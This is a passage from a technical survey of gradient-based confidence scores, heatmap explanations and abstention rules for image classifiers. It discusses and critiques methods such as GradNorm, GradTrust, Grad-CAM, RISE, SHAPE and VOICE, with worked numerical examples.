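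Results under natural shifts are mixed. For a network trained on synthetic pictures of twelve classes and tested on photographs, overall accuracy rose from 38.1% to 43.6%, but it fell for five of the classes, including buses, where it dropped from 38.1% to 19.6%. On rotated CIFAR-10 images, an ensemble was more accurate than the gradient method (47% against 45%) and gave better probabilities.

The size of the gradient also limits the method. ResNet-50 on ImageNet has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so the gradient of one image would have about two million entries. If the second network began with a layer of 300 values, as it does for CIFAR-10, that layer alone would have over 600 million weights. Prabhushankar and AlRegib acknowledge that the method is prohibitive with many classes.

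### Gradient size as a sign of unfamiliarity

Other methods use only the size of the gradient to detect images unlike the training data. In *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis*, Lee, Lehman and colleagues (2023) reason that an unfamiliar image needs features the network hasn't learned, so fitting any label to it should require larger changes to the network's weights. Their method, Purview, labels the image as belonging to every class at once, with a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no decision. It computes the gradient for every layer and keeps only the squared length for each set of weights. A small detector network then uses these squared lengths to classify the image as familiar or unfamiliar.

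For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Purview separated images of house numbers from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.999. On CIFAR-100, which looks much more like CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.858, below the Mahalanobis score's 0.895. These results are hard to apply to deployment because the detector learned from examples from the same unfamiliar dataset it was tested on, and an operator would have such examples only by knowing in advance what kind of unfamiliar images to expect. The gap in gradient size between familiar and unfamiliar images also shrank as the training data became more varied, from handwritten digits to CIFAR-10 to ImageNet.

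GradNorm needs no examples of unfamiliar images and no second network. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, impose a uniform label, $1/N$ for each class, which gives exactly the average of the gradients for the $N$ separate labels. Their score is the sum of the absolute values in the last layer's gradient. By the formula above, this is

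$$S(x) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i|\Big)\Big(\sum_k \big|p_k - \tfrac{1}{N}\big|\Big)$$

In the example, the first factor is 3 and the second is 1.13, so the score is 3.4. Huang and colleagues expect familiar images to have larger gradients, whereas Purview is based on the idea that unfamiliar images do. For this loss and layer, Huang and colleagues are right if familiar images produce longer feature vectors and more concentrated probabilities, because both factors then increase. Purview uses a different loss and all the layers, and its detector learns from examples whether larger or smaller gradients indicate an unfamiliar image.

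With a large ImageNet network and four sets of unfamiliar images, GradNorm had an average AUROC of 0.863 and a miss rate of 54.7%, compared with 0.827 and 71.0% for energy. However, GradNorm's performance depends heavily on the network. In Lee and colleagues' tests on networks trained on house numbers, its AUROC was at least 0.97 on every unfamiliar set with a ResNet, but between 0.38 and 0.42 with a DenseNet, worse than chance.

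### GradTrust

GradTrust is meant to find wrong predictions on ordinary images. Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *Counterfactual Gradients-based Quantification of Prediction Trust in Neural Networks*, compute it in four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and sort the classes by logit.
2. Build a label with a 1 for each of the ten likeliest alternatives to the prediction and a 0 for everything else, including the predicted class.
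3. Take the squared error between the logits and this label, and compute its gradient for the last layer's weights.
4. For each class, take the variance of the gradient across its weights. The score is the largest variance divided by the average variance of the alternatives.

A high score is supposed to mean that the prediction is trustworthy. The formula for the last layer shows what the score depends on. With squared error, the gradient for class $k$ is proportional to $(z_k - t_k)\,h$, so its variance is proportional to $(z_k - t_k)^2$ times the variance of the features. The second factor is the same for every class and cancels in the ratio:

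$$r = \frac{\max_k\,(z_k - t_k)^2}{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i \in A}(z_i - 1)^2}$$

where $A$ is the set of ten alternatives. The published notation leaves open whether the entries are squared before the variance is taken. That would turn the squares into fourth powers, but the features would still cancel. GradTrust is therefore a function of the logits alone, and an operator could compute it without any backward step.

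Suppose the predicted class has a logit of 8 and the only two alternatives have logits of 3 and 2. The score is 64 divided by the average of 4 and 1, or 25.6. If the runner-up's logit were 7, the score would fall to 3.5. Like the margin, GradTrust falls as the runner-up's logit rises, but it also depends on the overall level of the logits. Raising all three original logits by 3 leaves the margin and every softmax probability unchanged but lowers the score from 25.6 to 5.9.

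The evaluation used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and 14 pretrained networks. Its main measure was the area under the accuracy curve (AUAC), where the curve plots accuracy at each of 100 percentile levels of the images' scores. "Accuracy at a level" presumably means the accuracy on all images at or above it, since averaging the accuracy *within* equal-sized levels would give the overall accuracy whichever score was used. If so, AUAC is one minus the area under the risk-coverage curve. For the ten predictions in the first section it is 0.78, and a perfect ranking would give 0.89.

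The table gives the AUAC in percent for seven of the 14 networks, from the least to the most accurate.

| Network | Softmax confidence | Margin | GradTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 72.86 | 79.04 | 92.09 |
| ResNet-18 | 79.01 | 83.88 | 91.78 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.63 | 85.70 | 92.24 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 88.17 | 90.68 | 89.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.97 | 88.67 | 87.77 |
| Swin-B | 86.18 | 88.50 | 88.44 |
| MaxViT-T | 84.08 | 85.84 | 90.19 |

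GradTrust beat softmax confidence on all 14 networks, by nearly 13 points on ResNet-18. The plain margin beat GradTrust on five networks, all among the seven most accurate. The pattern was similar on videos, where GradTrust was ahead on three convolutional networks and the margin on two transformers. Purview (64.90) and GradNorm (71.93) did worse than softmax confidence on ResNet-18. This fits the earlier finding that a method can detect unfamiliar images well but still be poor at detecting errors.

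Two of the published figures are hard to reconcile with this reading of AUAC. AlexNet gets 56.5% of clean ImageNet images right, according to Hendrycks and Dietterich, so even a perfect ranking would have an AUAC of only about 88.8, below GradTrust's 92.09. The comparison also lists negative log-likelihood at 85.38 on ResNet-18. The paper doesn't define its version, but for the predicted class this is $-\ln$ of the confidence, which ranks images in the same order and should have the same AUAC as confidence, 79.01. Until somebody recomputes the results with a standard measure such as AUROC, the large lead on older networks is weak evidence.

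GradTrust has no upper limit, and its range differs between networks, so an operator would have to set a threshold for each network using labelled images. Some of the predictions with the lowest scores were wrong only in that they did not match the label. Prabhushankar and AlRegib show, for example, a laptop that the classifier called a notebook computer and a picture containing both a horn and a stage.

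### Do gradients add anything?

Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, argue that gradient scores work because they combine the size of the features with the output probabilities, and that the gradients themselves are unnecessary. The algebra supports this for the last layer, where the entire gradient can be computed by multiplication from $h$ and the probabilities and so contains no additional information. The same reasoning applies to the robustness argument in *Introspective Learning*, which holds that noise must disrupt $N$ relations between classes to change the second network's prediction. All $N$ come from one feature vector and one set of logits, so noise that alters these alters every relation at once.

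The experiments support the objection too. Igoe and colleagues tested seven gradient scores, each computed for the last layer and for the whole network, on the six possible pairings of handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10. GradNorm had an average AUROC of 0.906, and the best gradient score had 0.926. GradNorm's second factor alone, which measures how far the probabilities are from uniform, had 0.935. These differences are small compared with the variation between pairings, so they show only that a score without gradients can do as well, not that gradients do harm.

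On ImageNet, the features did matter. Repeating the GradNorm experiment with the original code reproduced the result to within 0.001. But multiplying the size of the features by the negative energy scored 0.879, compared with 0.864 for GradNorm, and did better on all four unfamiliar datasets.

One reply is that a method can benefit from the form of its input even when the information is the same. Prabhushankar and AlRegib retrained the last part of ResNet-18 on the plain features, using one to four layers, and accuracy on the corrupted images was 63.6% to 67.9%. A single layer trained on the gradients reached 71.0% with about as many weights as the four-layer version, so the extra weights are unlikely to explain the gain. A single layer can't multiply features by logits, so receiving the products as input could help. However, the products would be just as useful if the program computed them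 directly. It is also unclear whether the plain features were rescaled in the same way as the gradients, and a difference in rescaling might account for part of the gain.

Another of their experiments suggests a smaller benefit from gradients. They started from networks trained with SimCLR, a method that learns features without labels, and added an ordinary classifier on top. For ResNet-18, the classifier alone raised accuracy on corrupted images from 70.28% to 72.79%, and using its gradients raised accuracy to 73.32%. Across four networks, the gradients added 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points.

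The algebra doesn't show whether the objection holds for earlier layers, because their gradients also depend on values inside the network that $h$ and the probabilities don't determine. The results for those layers mostly support the objection. Huang and colleagues found that GradNorm's miss rate rose from 54.7% to 69.4% when they used the gradients of all layers instead of only the last. Igoe and colleagues then designed a score to test whether unfamiliar images require new features. They computed the gradient for the new image together with one training image from each class, so that the weight change would have to fit the familiar images as well. The earlier layers should have helped if the need for new features explained the method's success, but the average AUROC was 0.787 with all layers and 0.925 with only the last.

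Both tests reduce the gradients of all layers to a single number, which the layers with the most weights can dominate. Purview keeps a separate number for each set of weights. In plots for a network trained on handwritten digits, Lee and colleagues found that gradient sizes separated familiar from unfamiliar images in layers where the sizes of the forward values overlapped. The gradients of earlier layers may therefore contain useful information that is lost in a single number. A fair comparison would train one detector on the forward values of every layer and an identical one on the gradients, then test both on kinds of images that neither had seen.

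## Explanations as evidence about a prediction

The methods in the previous section passed gradients to another program. Gradients can also produce a heatmap, which marks the parts of an image on which a prediction depended. A low score indicates only that a label is doubtful, while a heatmap might also show the operator why. A heatmap is useful evidence only if it reflects what the network computed and looks different for wrong predictions than for right ones. Researchers have tested the first condition far more often than the second.

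*Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (AlRegib and Prabhushankar, 2022) sorts explanations by the question they answer: why this class, why this class rather than another, and what if the evidence had been different.

### Why this class?

The most direct method is occlusion, which covers part of the image and measures how much the probability of the class falls. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across each picture and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in one of the upper layers responded to the lettering, but the label depended most on a wheel. A strong internal response to part of an image therefore doesn't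 prove that the label depends on that part.

Occlusion can miss redundant evidence. Suppose a classifier can recognise a stop sign from either its outline or the word on it. Covering either one lowers the probability from 0.97 to 0.95, but covering both lowers it to 0.10. A small square never covers both, so both look unimportant in the heatmap. The method is also slow, because moving a 32-pixel square 16 pixels at a time over a 224 × 224 pixel image requires 169 runs of the network.

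Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last convolutional layer, whose output consists of many small grids called feature maps. Each map $A^k$ records how strongly one feature responds at each of $Z$ positions. The method computes the gradient of the class's logit $z_c$ with respect to every value in a map and averages it over the positions, which gives the map a weight:

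$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Finally, it enlarges the small grid to the size of the image.

Suppose a network has only two feature maps on a grid of four positions, one for red edges and one for tall dark shapes, and computes each logit as a weighted sum of the two maps' averages. The weights are 2 and −1 for "hump", whose symbol is low, and 2 and −3 for "yield", which has no symbol. For the deer sign, the maps might look like this:

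| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red edges | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Tall dark shapes | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| "Hump" before ReLU | 2 | 2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 2 |
| "Yield" before ReLU | 2 | 2 | −1.5 | −4.5 | −2 |
| "Hump" minus "yield" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

In a network of this design, the values at each position before ReLU add up exactly to the logit. ReLU then removes the two lower values, so the finished heatmap for "hump" marks only the red edges at the top, and the operator can't see that the deer counted against the label.

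The values also describe positions in the last convolutional layer, where each position combines information from a large area of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion on 2,510 images and found a rank correlation of 0.254. This was higher than for three earlier methods (0.168 to 0.220) but still low, so Grad-CAM and occlusion often differ on which parts of an image matter.

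### Why this class rather than another?

To explain why the network preferred class $P$ to class $Q$, Contrast-CAM replaces the gradient of the logit with the gradient of a loss. AlRegib and Prabhushankar impose the label $Q$, as in the previous section, and send the resulting loss back to the feature maps. For cross-entropy, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \sum_c p_c\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} - \frac{\partial z_Q}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

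If the network is nearly certain of $P$, the sum almost equals the gradient for $P$ alone. The contrastive heatmap before ReLU is then the Grad-CAM map for $P$ minus the one for $Q$, as in the last row of the table. The red edges cancel because both signs have them, and the map highlights the deer.

The highlighted shape lowers the score for "yield" by 6 and the score for "hump" by only 2, so it counts against both classes. A person who saw the heatmap might conclude that the deer looks like a hump, when it only counts less against "hump" than against "yield". The contrast isolates what separates the two labels, but it doesn't show whether either is plausible.

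AlRegib and Prabhushankar illustrate the method with a spoonbill. The heatmap for "why spoonbill rather than flamingo?" highlights the neck, which lacks a flamingo's S-shape, whereas the one for "why spoonbill?" highlights the body and head, even though a flamingo's body has the same shape and colour. They also claim that the three types of explanation together are complete, because the class probabilities add up to one and each can be split into a part involving the chosen features and a part involving the rest. That split is possible for any choice of features, so it is not evidence that a heatmap highlights the right ones.

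### What would change the answer?

Reversing the sign of the gradient in Grad-CAM gives a simple counterfactual heatmap. In the example, the map for "hump" becomes 0, 0, 0.5 and 1.5, so it highlights the deer, whose removal would raise the "hump" logit from 2 to 4. Selvaraju and colleagues used this method on a picture of a dog and a cat to find, for each animal, the regions whose removal would make the network more confident of that animal.

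Other methods produce an altered image that receives a different label. Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026), in *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, start from the original image $x_0$, choose a target class $t$ and minimise a sum of three terms:

$$\max\Big(0,\ \max_{j\ne t}p_j(x)-p_t(x)\Big)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j}W_{ij}\,\sigma_i\,\sigma_j+\lambda_2\|x-x_0\|^2$$

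The first term reaches zero when the target class's score equals that of the strongest alternative. The last term keeps the overall change small. In the middle term, $\sigma_i$ is 0 for an unchanged pixel and close to 1 for one that has changed substantially, and $W_{ij}$ grows with the distance between two pixels. The penalty for two fully changed pixels is about 0.12 if they are neighbours and almost 1 if they are ten pixels apart. The search therefore tends to produce compact edits, such as closing a gap in a handwritten digit, rather than scattered specks.

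A variant, tested on photographs of flowers, penalises changes far from an edge. In 50 images that a ResNet-18 had misclassified, the variant's corrections altered fewer pixels than those of two earlier methods and lay closer to visible outlines. However, the target in these experiments was the true label, which an operator doesn't have in deployment. The operator could target the second most likely class instead, but Kuriabov and colleagues didn't test whether labels that are easy to change are more often wrong.

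They do use the same search to measure a classifier's robustness. For each image and each class, they check whether any alteration within a fixed budget produces that class, and they collect the results in a table called a tolerance-region confusion matrix. They tested four classifiers on 100 images of handwritten digits. Multiplying their summary score by ten gives the average number of wrong classes, out of nine, that the search could reach from an image:

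| Classifier | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Decision tree | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Logistic regression | 1.06 | 2.06 | 2.78 |
| Convolutional network | 2.80 | 7.37 | 9.00 |

The convolutional network was the most accurate on unaltered digits, but at the largest budget the search could make it classify every image as any other digit. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the network because the search used its own gradients. For the other three classifiers, the search used the gradients of a neural network trained to imitate them, then checked the result on the original classifier. If an alteration fooled only the imitation, the class could count as unreachable.

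The result also limits what a counterfactual image can explain. Adversarial attacks solve nearly the same problem as counterfactual generation, but without the preference for compact edits. If a small edit can turn any 4 into any other digit, then the edit that turns a particular 4 into a 9 is weak evidence of why the network classified it as a 4.

### Evidence in the wrong place

A heatmap can cast doubt on a label by highlighting something that shouldn't matter. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search. It did well on further pictures from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on the test set. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The training pictures were biased, since 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Selvaraju and colleagues then added female doctors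 and male nurses while keeping the number of pictures the same, and the retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set.

A heatmap can also explain a single mistake. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, examined a picture of several sheep in which a ResNet-50 had also detected a cow. The heatmap for "cow" marked the one black sheep, and they suggest that the training images contained few black sheep.

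In both cases, people could recognise the problem because they knew what the label "doctor" or "sheep" should depend on. An automatic rule would need to know where the object is, and even then it would raise many false alarms. The localisation results that Selvaraju and colleagues published give a rough estimate of how many. They drew a box around the largest bright region of each Grad-CAM map and counted an image as correct if both the label and the box were right. VGG-16, an older convolutional network, mislabelled 30.4% of the ImageNet images, and the label, the box or both were wrong for 56.5%. So 26.1% of all images had the right label and the wrong box. A rule that distrusted every label whose box was wrong would have flagged 37.5% of the correct labels. Some of those boxes were probably too large or too small because Grad-CAM maps are coarse.

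Petsiuk and colleagues argue against judging heatmaps by their overlap with the object. A classifier may recognise a car partly by the road, and a heatmap that marks the road is then accurate. An operator who sees a highlight beside the object can't tell from the heatmap alone whether it is wrong or the network relies on the background. The operator can find out by painting out the highlighted area and running the network again.

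### When the heatmap moves and the label stays

Slight noise can move a heatmap's highlight from one part of a sign to another even when the prediction is stable, so the movement doesn't by itself show that the label rests on weak evidence. For example, a toy classifier might output the larger of two feature values. With values of 1.00 and 0.99, its gradient is (1, 0), so all the importance falls on the first feature. With 0.99 and 1.00, the gradient is (0, 1), and all the importance moves to the second feature, although the output is 1.00 in both cases and the label was never close to changing.

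Real networks contain many such switches, and an attacker can exploit them. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for imperceptible changes to the image that moved the heatmap without changing the network's label. An unstable heatmap may therefore mean that the label is fragile, or only that the explanation is.

A heatmap can also stay the same when the prediction changes. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a picture of a dog and a cat until a VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$, but the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog, and the one for "tiger cat" still marked the cat. They present this as robustness to adversarial noise. It is also a weakness for an operator, because an unchanged heatmap gives no warning of the attack.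 They don't report the map for "airliner", the one an operator would see.

Certified explanations come with a mathematical guarantee that small changes to the image can't alter them. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, mark the most important pixels in the heatmaps of many noisy copies of an image and take a vote for each pixel. If the noise has standard deviation $s$ and a share $q$ of the votes on a pixel agree, then by the standard result for such votes, no change to the image shorter than $s\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$ can reverse the majority. With $s = 0.25$, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and $q = 0.9$, the limit is 0.32. Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values of a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of that length alters each value by only about a fifth of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

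The guarantee applies to the result of the vote, which can differ from the original heatmap. It covers only stability, so a method that always highlighted the centre of the picture would satisfy it.

### Deletion and insertion tests

Petsiuk and colleagues test whether a heatmap reflects the network's computation by deleting pixels in order of importance, most important first, and tracking the probability of the class. If the heatmap is accurate, the probability should drop quickly, which leaves a small area under the probability curve. Suppose the probability of "stop" starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 as each further quarter of the pixels is deleted, giving an area of 0.23. If another heatmap's order gives 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.05, the area is 0.52, so the first heatmap did better. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the most important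 pixels first, so a larger area is better.

Petsiuk and colleagues also introduced RISE, a heatmap method that needs only the network's outputs. It multiplies the image $I$ by thousands of random masks $M$, which keep some regions and black out the rest. The importance of a pixel $\lambda$ is the average output over the masks that keep it:

$$S(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(I\odot M)\mid M(\lambda)=1\big]$$

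Both the tests and RISE can produce images with grey or black holes, which are unlike the training data, so a fall in probability may come from the holes themselves and not from the loss of evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that an oval patch restored to a plain background can look like a balloon to the network. They start the insertion test from a blurred picture because blur creates fewer sharp edges, but this raises the scores of every method. They use a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

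The LAION-C experiment from the first section suggests how much unfamiliarity can matter. Training a large model on images covered with pasted patches greatly raised its accuracy on such images, so many of the pictures it originally got wrong must have contained the evidence it needed. A deletion test would have attributed the entire loss of accuracy to the covered pixels.

### A heatmap that people cannot read

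Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2024), in *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?*, built a method called SHAPE to challenge these tests. It measures how far the output falls, on average, when masks hide a pixel:

$$N(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(I)-f(I\odot M)\mid M(\lambda)=0\big]$$

The resulting heatmaps are mostly blotches scattered over the picture, and Chowdhury and colleagues judge them almost entirely incomprehensible. They judged from examples and didn't run a study with readers. The table gives average scores on ImageNet pictures. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the gradients differently.

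| Network and test | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | RISE | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, insertion | 0.684 | 0.712 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
| ResNet-50, deletion | 0.223 | 0.209 | 0.091 | 0.104 |
| ResNet-101, insertion | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.788 | 0.844 |
| ResNet-101, deletion | 0.174 | 0.166 | 0.150 | 0.088 |
| VGG-16, insertion | 0.614 | 0.642 | 0.755 | 0.731 |
| VGG-16, deletion | 0.118 | 0.134 | 0.099 | 0.101 |

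SHAPE beat both versions of Grad-CAM on every test. It beat RISE on both tests for ResNet-101 and, by a tiny margin, on insertion for ResNet-50. It did slightly worse than RISE on the other three tests.

Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the tests are unsound and that people must help judge explanations. Unreadable maps alone don't show that the tests are unsound, because if a network relies on scattered patches, an accurate heatmap will be scattered too. Petsiuk and colleagues designed the tests to ignore human opinion because a network may use evidence that makes no sense to people.

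The formulas suggest a more serious objection. Chowdhury and colleagues present SHAPE as the inverse of RISE, with one measuring whether a region is necessary and the other whether it is sufficient. But let $p$ be the probability that a mask keeps a pixel and $F$ the average output over all masks. The averages for kept and hidden pixels must combine to give $F$, from which it follows that

$$N(\lambda)=f(I)-\frac{F}{1-p}+\frac{p}{1-p}\,S(\lambda)$$

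Only the last term differs between pixels, so given enough masks of the same kind, SHAPE and RISE rank all pixels in the same order and must get the same scores. The gaps in the table must come from differences in the masks or from chance.

Chance could play a large part. SHAPE used 6,000 masks that keep about a tenth of the image, so roughly 5,400 of them hide any given pixel, give or take 23. The published formula divides by the expected number of masks, so a pixel hidden 23 more times than expected gains about 0.004 if the original probability is 0.9. If the average output is 0.03 when an important pixel is visible and 0.01 when an unimportant one is, their true SHAPE scores differ by only 0.002. Noise of this size would produce blotches, and deleting blotches all over a picture may damage it faster than deleting one compact region. The comparison doesn't include a randomly generated heatmap,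 which would have been a useful control.

### VOICE

VOICE produces a second heatmap, which is meant to show where the first is uncertain. Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *VOICE*, start from the law of total variance. Let $y$ be the network's output and $S$ the part of the image that an explanation keeps:

$$V[y]=V\big[E(y\mid S)\big]+E\big[V(y\mid S)\big]$$

Suppose two explanations keep different halves of a stop sign, and the rest of the picture can take two forms. With the first half, the probability of "stop" is 0.9 or 0.7, and with the second it is 0.6 or 0.2. The averages of 0.8 and 0.4 have a variance of 0.04, which is the first term. The variances within the halves are 0.01 and 0.04, and their average, 0.025, is the second term. The two terms add up to 0.065, the variance of all four probabilities.

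Prabhushankar and AlRegib argue that masking tests deal only with the first term, because they compare how well different explanations preserve the output. The second term comes from whatever the explanation left out. Trying every combination of the remaining features would take far too long, and most combinations wouldn't change the label. They therefore use contrastive heatmaps as a finite sample of the left-out features, concentrating on those that could change the label to another class. The procedure has three steps:

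1. Run the image through the network and note the predicted class $P$.
2. For every class $Q$ with a probability above 0.00001, compute the contrastive heatmap for "why $P$ rather than $Q$?"
3. At each pixel, take the variance across these heatmaps. Rescaled, the variances form the uncertainty map.

The law of total variance motivates this procedure but doesn't justify it, because the law describes the variance of the network's output, whereas VOICE measures how much heatmaps vary between classes. The first term of the contrastive gradient, the sum over all classes, is the same for every $Q$, so before ReLU it doesn't affect the variance. The variance comes from differences among the Grad-CAM maps of the plausible classes. The number of plausible classes depends on the softmax probabilities and is usually higher for an unconfident prediction, so VOICE may partly reflect confidence.

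Two measures reduce the maps to numbers. Overlap is the number of pixels that both the heatmap and the uncertainty map highlight, divided by the number that at least one of them highlights. If the heatmap covers 20 pixels, the uncertainty map 30, and 10 are in both, the overlap is 10/40 = 0.25. A high overlap is supposed to mean that the network is uncertain about the features it used. The signal-to-noise ratio is the mean of the uncertainty map divided by its standard deviation. If a tenth of the pixels have the value 1 and the rest are 0, the ratio is 0.33, and if half of them have the value 1, it rises to 1. A high signal-to-noise ratio is usually good, but here it is a bad sign because it means the uncertainty is spread over much of the image.

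Prabhushankar and AlRegib tested both measures on 500 random ImageNet images, with six networks and four heatmap methods. The results for Grad-CAM were as follows:

| Network | Overlap, right predictions | Overlap, wrong predictions | Ratio, right predictions | Ratio, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.53 | 0.62 | 1.04 | 1.30 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| VGG-16 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
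| ResNet-18 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 1.74 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 1.15 | 1.46 |
| Swin-B | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 1.01 |

The ratio was higher for wrong predictions in all 24 combinations of network and method, and the overlap was higher in 22. Both exceptions involved Swin-B, the only transformer. With Grad-CAM++, its overlap was 14% lower for wrong predictions. Prabhushankar and AlRegib attribute this to enlarging a 7 by 7 grid, which makes highlighted regions touch, and they show that the overlap becomes higher for wrong predictions when the maps keep only their brighter pixels. But ResNet-18 also ends in a 7 by 7 grid, and its overlap was higher for wrong predictions even with the original setting.

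The averages don't show how well either measure would catch individual errors. For DenseNet-169, the average ratio differs by 0.31 between right and wrong predictions. If the ratios in each group were normally distributed, the AUROC would be 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups, but only 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.6. VOICE reports neither the spread nor an AUROC, and it doesn't compare the measures with plain confidence, which needs no heatmaps. An operator would also have to set a separate threshold for each network, since SqueezeNet's right predictions have a higher average overlap than AlexNet's wrong ones.

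The results are less consistent for noisy or corrupted images. When Prabhushankar and AlRegib added increasing amounts of noise to a photograph of a spoonbill, the label stayed correct even as the evidence got worse, while the overlap for Grad-CAM gradually fell. On CIFAR-10 images corrupted by blur or changes in contrast, the two measures followed the log-likelihood, a score that requires the true label. On JPEG-compressed images, they diverged from it when the prediction was wrong.

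Their adversarial example is more encouraging. An attack changed the label of a dog from "bull mastiff" to "boxer". Grad-CAM highlighted the same features of the dog for both labels, but the uncertainty map moved from the area around the dog's face to the face of a cat in the same picture. This is only one image, and they acknowledge that the overlap measure can't capture such a shift. In another example, an unfamiliar image had a high overlap even though its label was right.

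A detector trained on complete maps might do better than one that uses two summary numbers. The gradient experiments in the previous section suggest training an identical detector on the class probabilities and features as a control. Grad-CAM maps are computed from the network's own feature maps and weights, so a detector might gain little from receiving the same information as a heatmap.

### Heatmaps of a network that knows nothing

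*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its heatmaps should look different from those of the trained network. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation, which sends only positive values backwards through the network, produced nearly the same heatmaps for both networks. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the output of guided backpropagation by the Grad-CAM map.

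These methods failed because they largely reproduce the edges in the image, which are the same whatever the network has learned. An outline of a dog still looks like a convincing explanation for "dog". The result also affects the early evidence for Grad-CAM, because Selvaraju and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM when they asked people to judge which of two networks was more reliable.

The test can rule out a method that ignores the network, but passing it doesn't show that a method describes the network correctly. A heatmap of pure noise would pass if the noise changed with the weights. Similarly, Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that uninformative heatmaps can easily score well on such checks.

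### Cues nobody thought to look for

The example of the doctors and nurses suggests that heatmaps can uncover a misleading cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this systematically in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added artificial cues to training images so that the networks verifiably relied on them, then evaluated three types of explanation: heatmaps, concept-based explanations and lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction. None was effective when the user didn't know the cue in advance, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background.

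This is partly a limitation of heatmaps, which can mark the background but can't show that its blur mattered and its colour didn't. When the highlighted region was a hairstyle, a familiar stereotype helped people interpret it.

Adebayo and colleagues also found that heatmaps sometimes indicated a misleading cue in networks that didn't rely on it. An operator who trusted these heatmaps could reject a sound classifier or spend time collecting images to fix a problem that didn't exist.

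*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the conclusion that explanations lack the necessary information. It measures how well the explanations of networks that rely on a misleading cue can be told apart from those of networks that don't. The explanations often differed substantially, but in ways that people could rarely see. This favours giving heatmaps to a program instead of a person. However, the program needs examples from both kinds of network, and an operator who could supply those would already know which cue to look for.

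## Withholding a label or giving several

The simplest way to act on a doubtful prediction is to abstain, withholding the label when a score is too low. A system can also return several labels instead of one. Both methods can keep users from treating a doubtful label as reliable, but neither corrects a mistake.

### When withholding costs less than answering

Suppose a wrong label costs $c_e$ and a withheld one costs $c_a$, for example the price of having a person look at the picture. If the label is right with probability $p$, answering costs $(1-p)\,c_e$ on average. Withholding is cheaper when this exceeds $c_a$, that is, when

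$$p < 1 - \frac{c_a}{c_e}$$

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who studied rejection in character recognition in 1957. If the penalty is 1 for withholding a label and 5 for an error, the threshold is 0.80. The system then labels six of the ten images in the first section, one of them wrongly, and withholds a label for the other four, for a total penalty of 5 + 4 = 9. The total would be 20 if it labeled all ten and 10 if it labeled none.

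The rule uses the confidence as $p$, so it is optimal only if the confidences are calibrated. This classifier is overconfident, and a threshold above 0.95 would have given a loss of 8.

A single confidence threshold is also not enough when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose the classifier gives "hump" a probability of 0.90 and "stop" 0.10, and mistaking a stop sign for a hump has a loss of 50. Answering "hump" has an expected loss of 0.10 × 50 = 5, so withholding the label is better if its loss is below 5, despite the high confidence.

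### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

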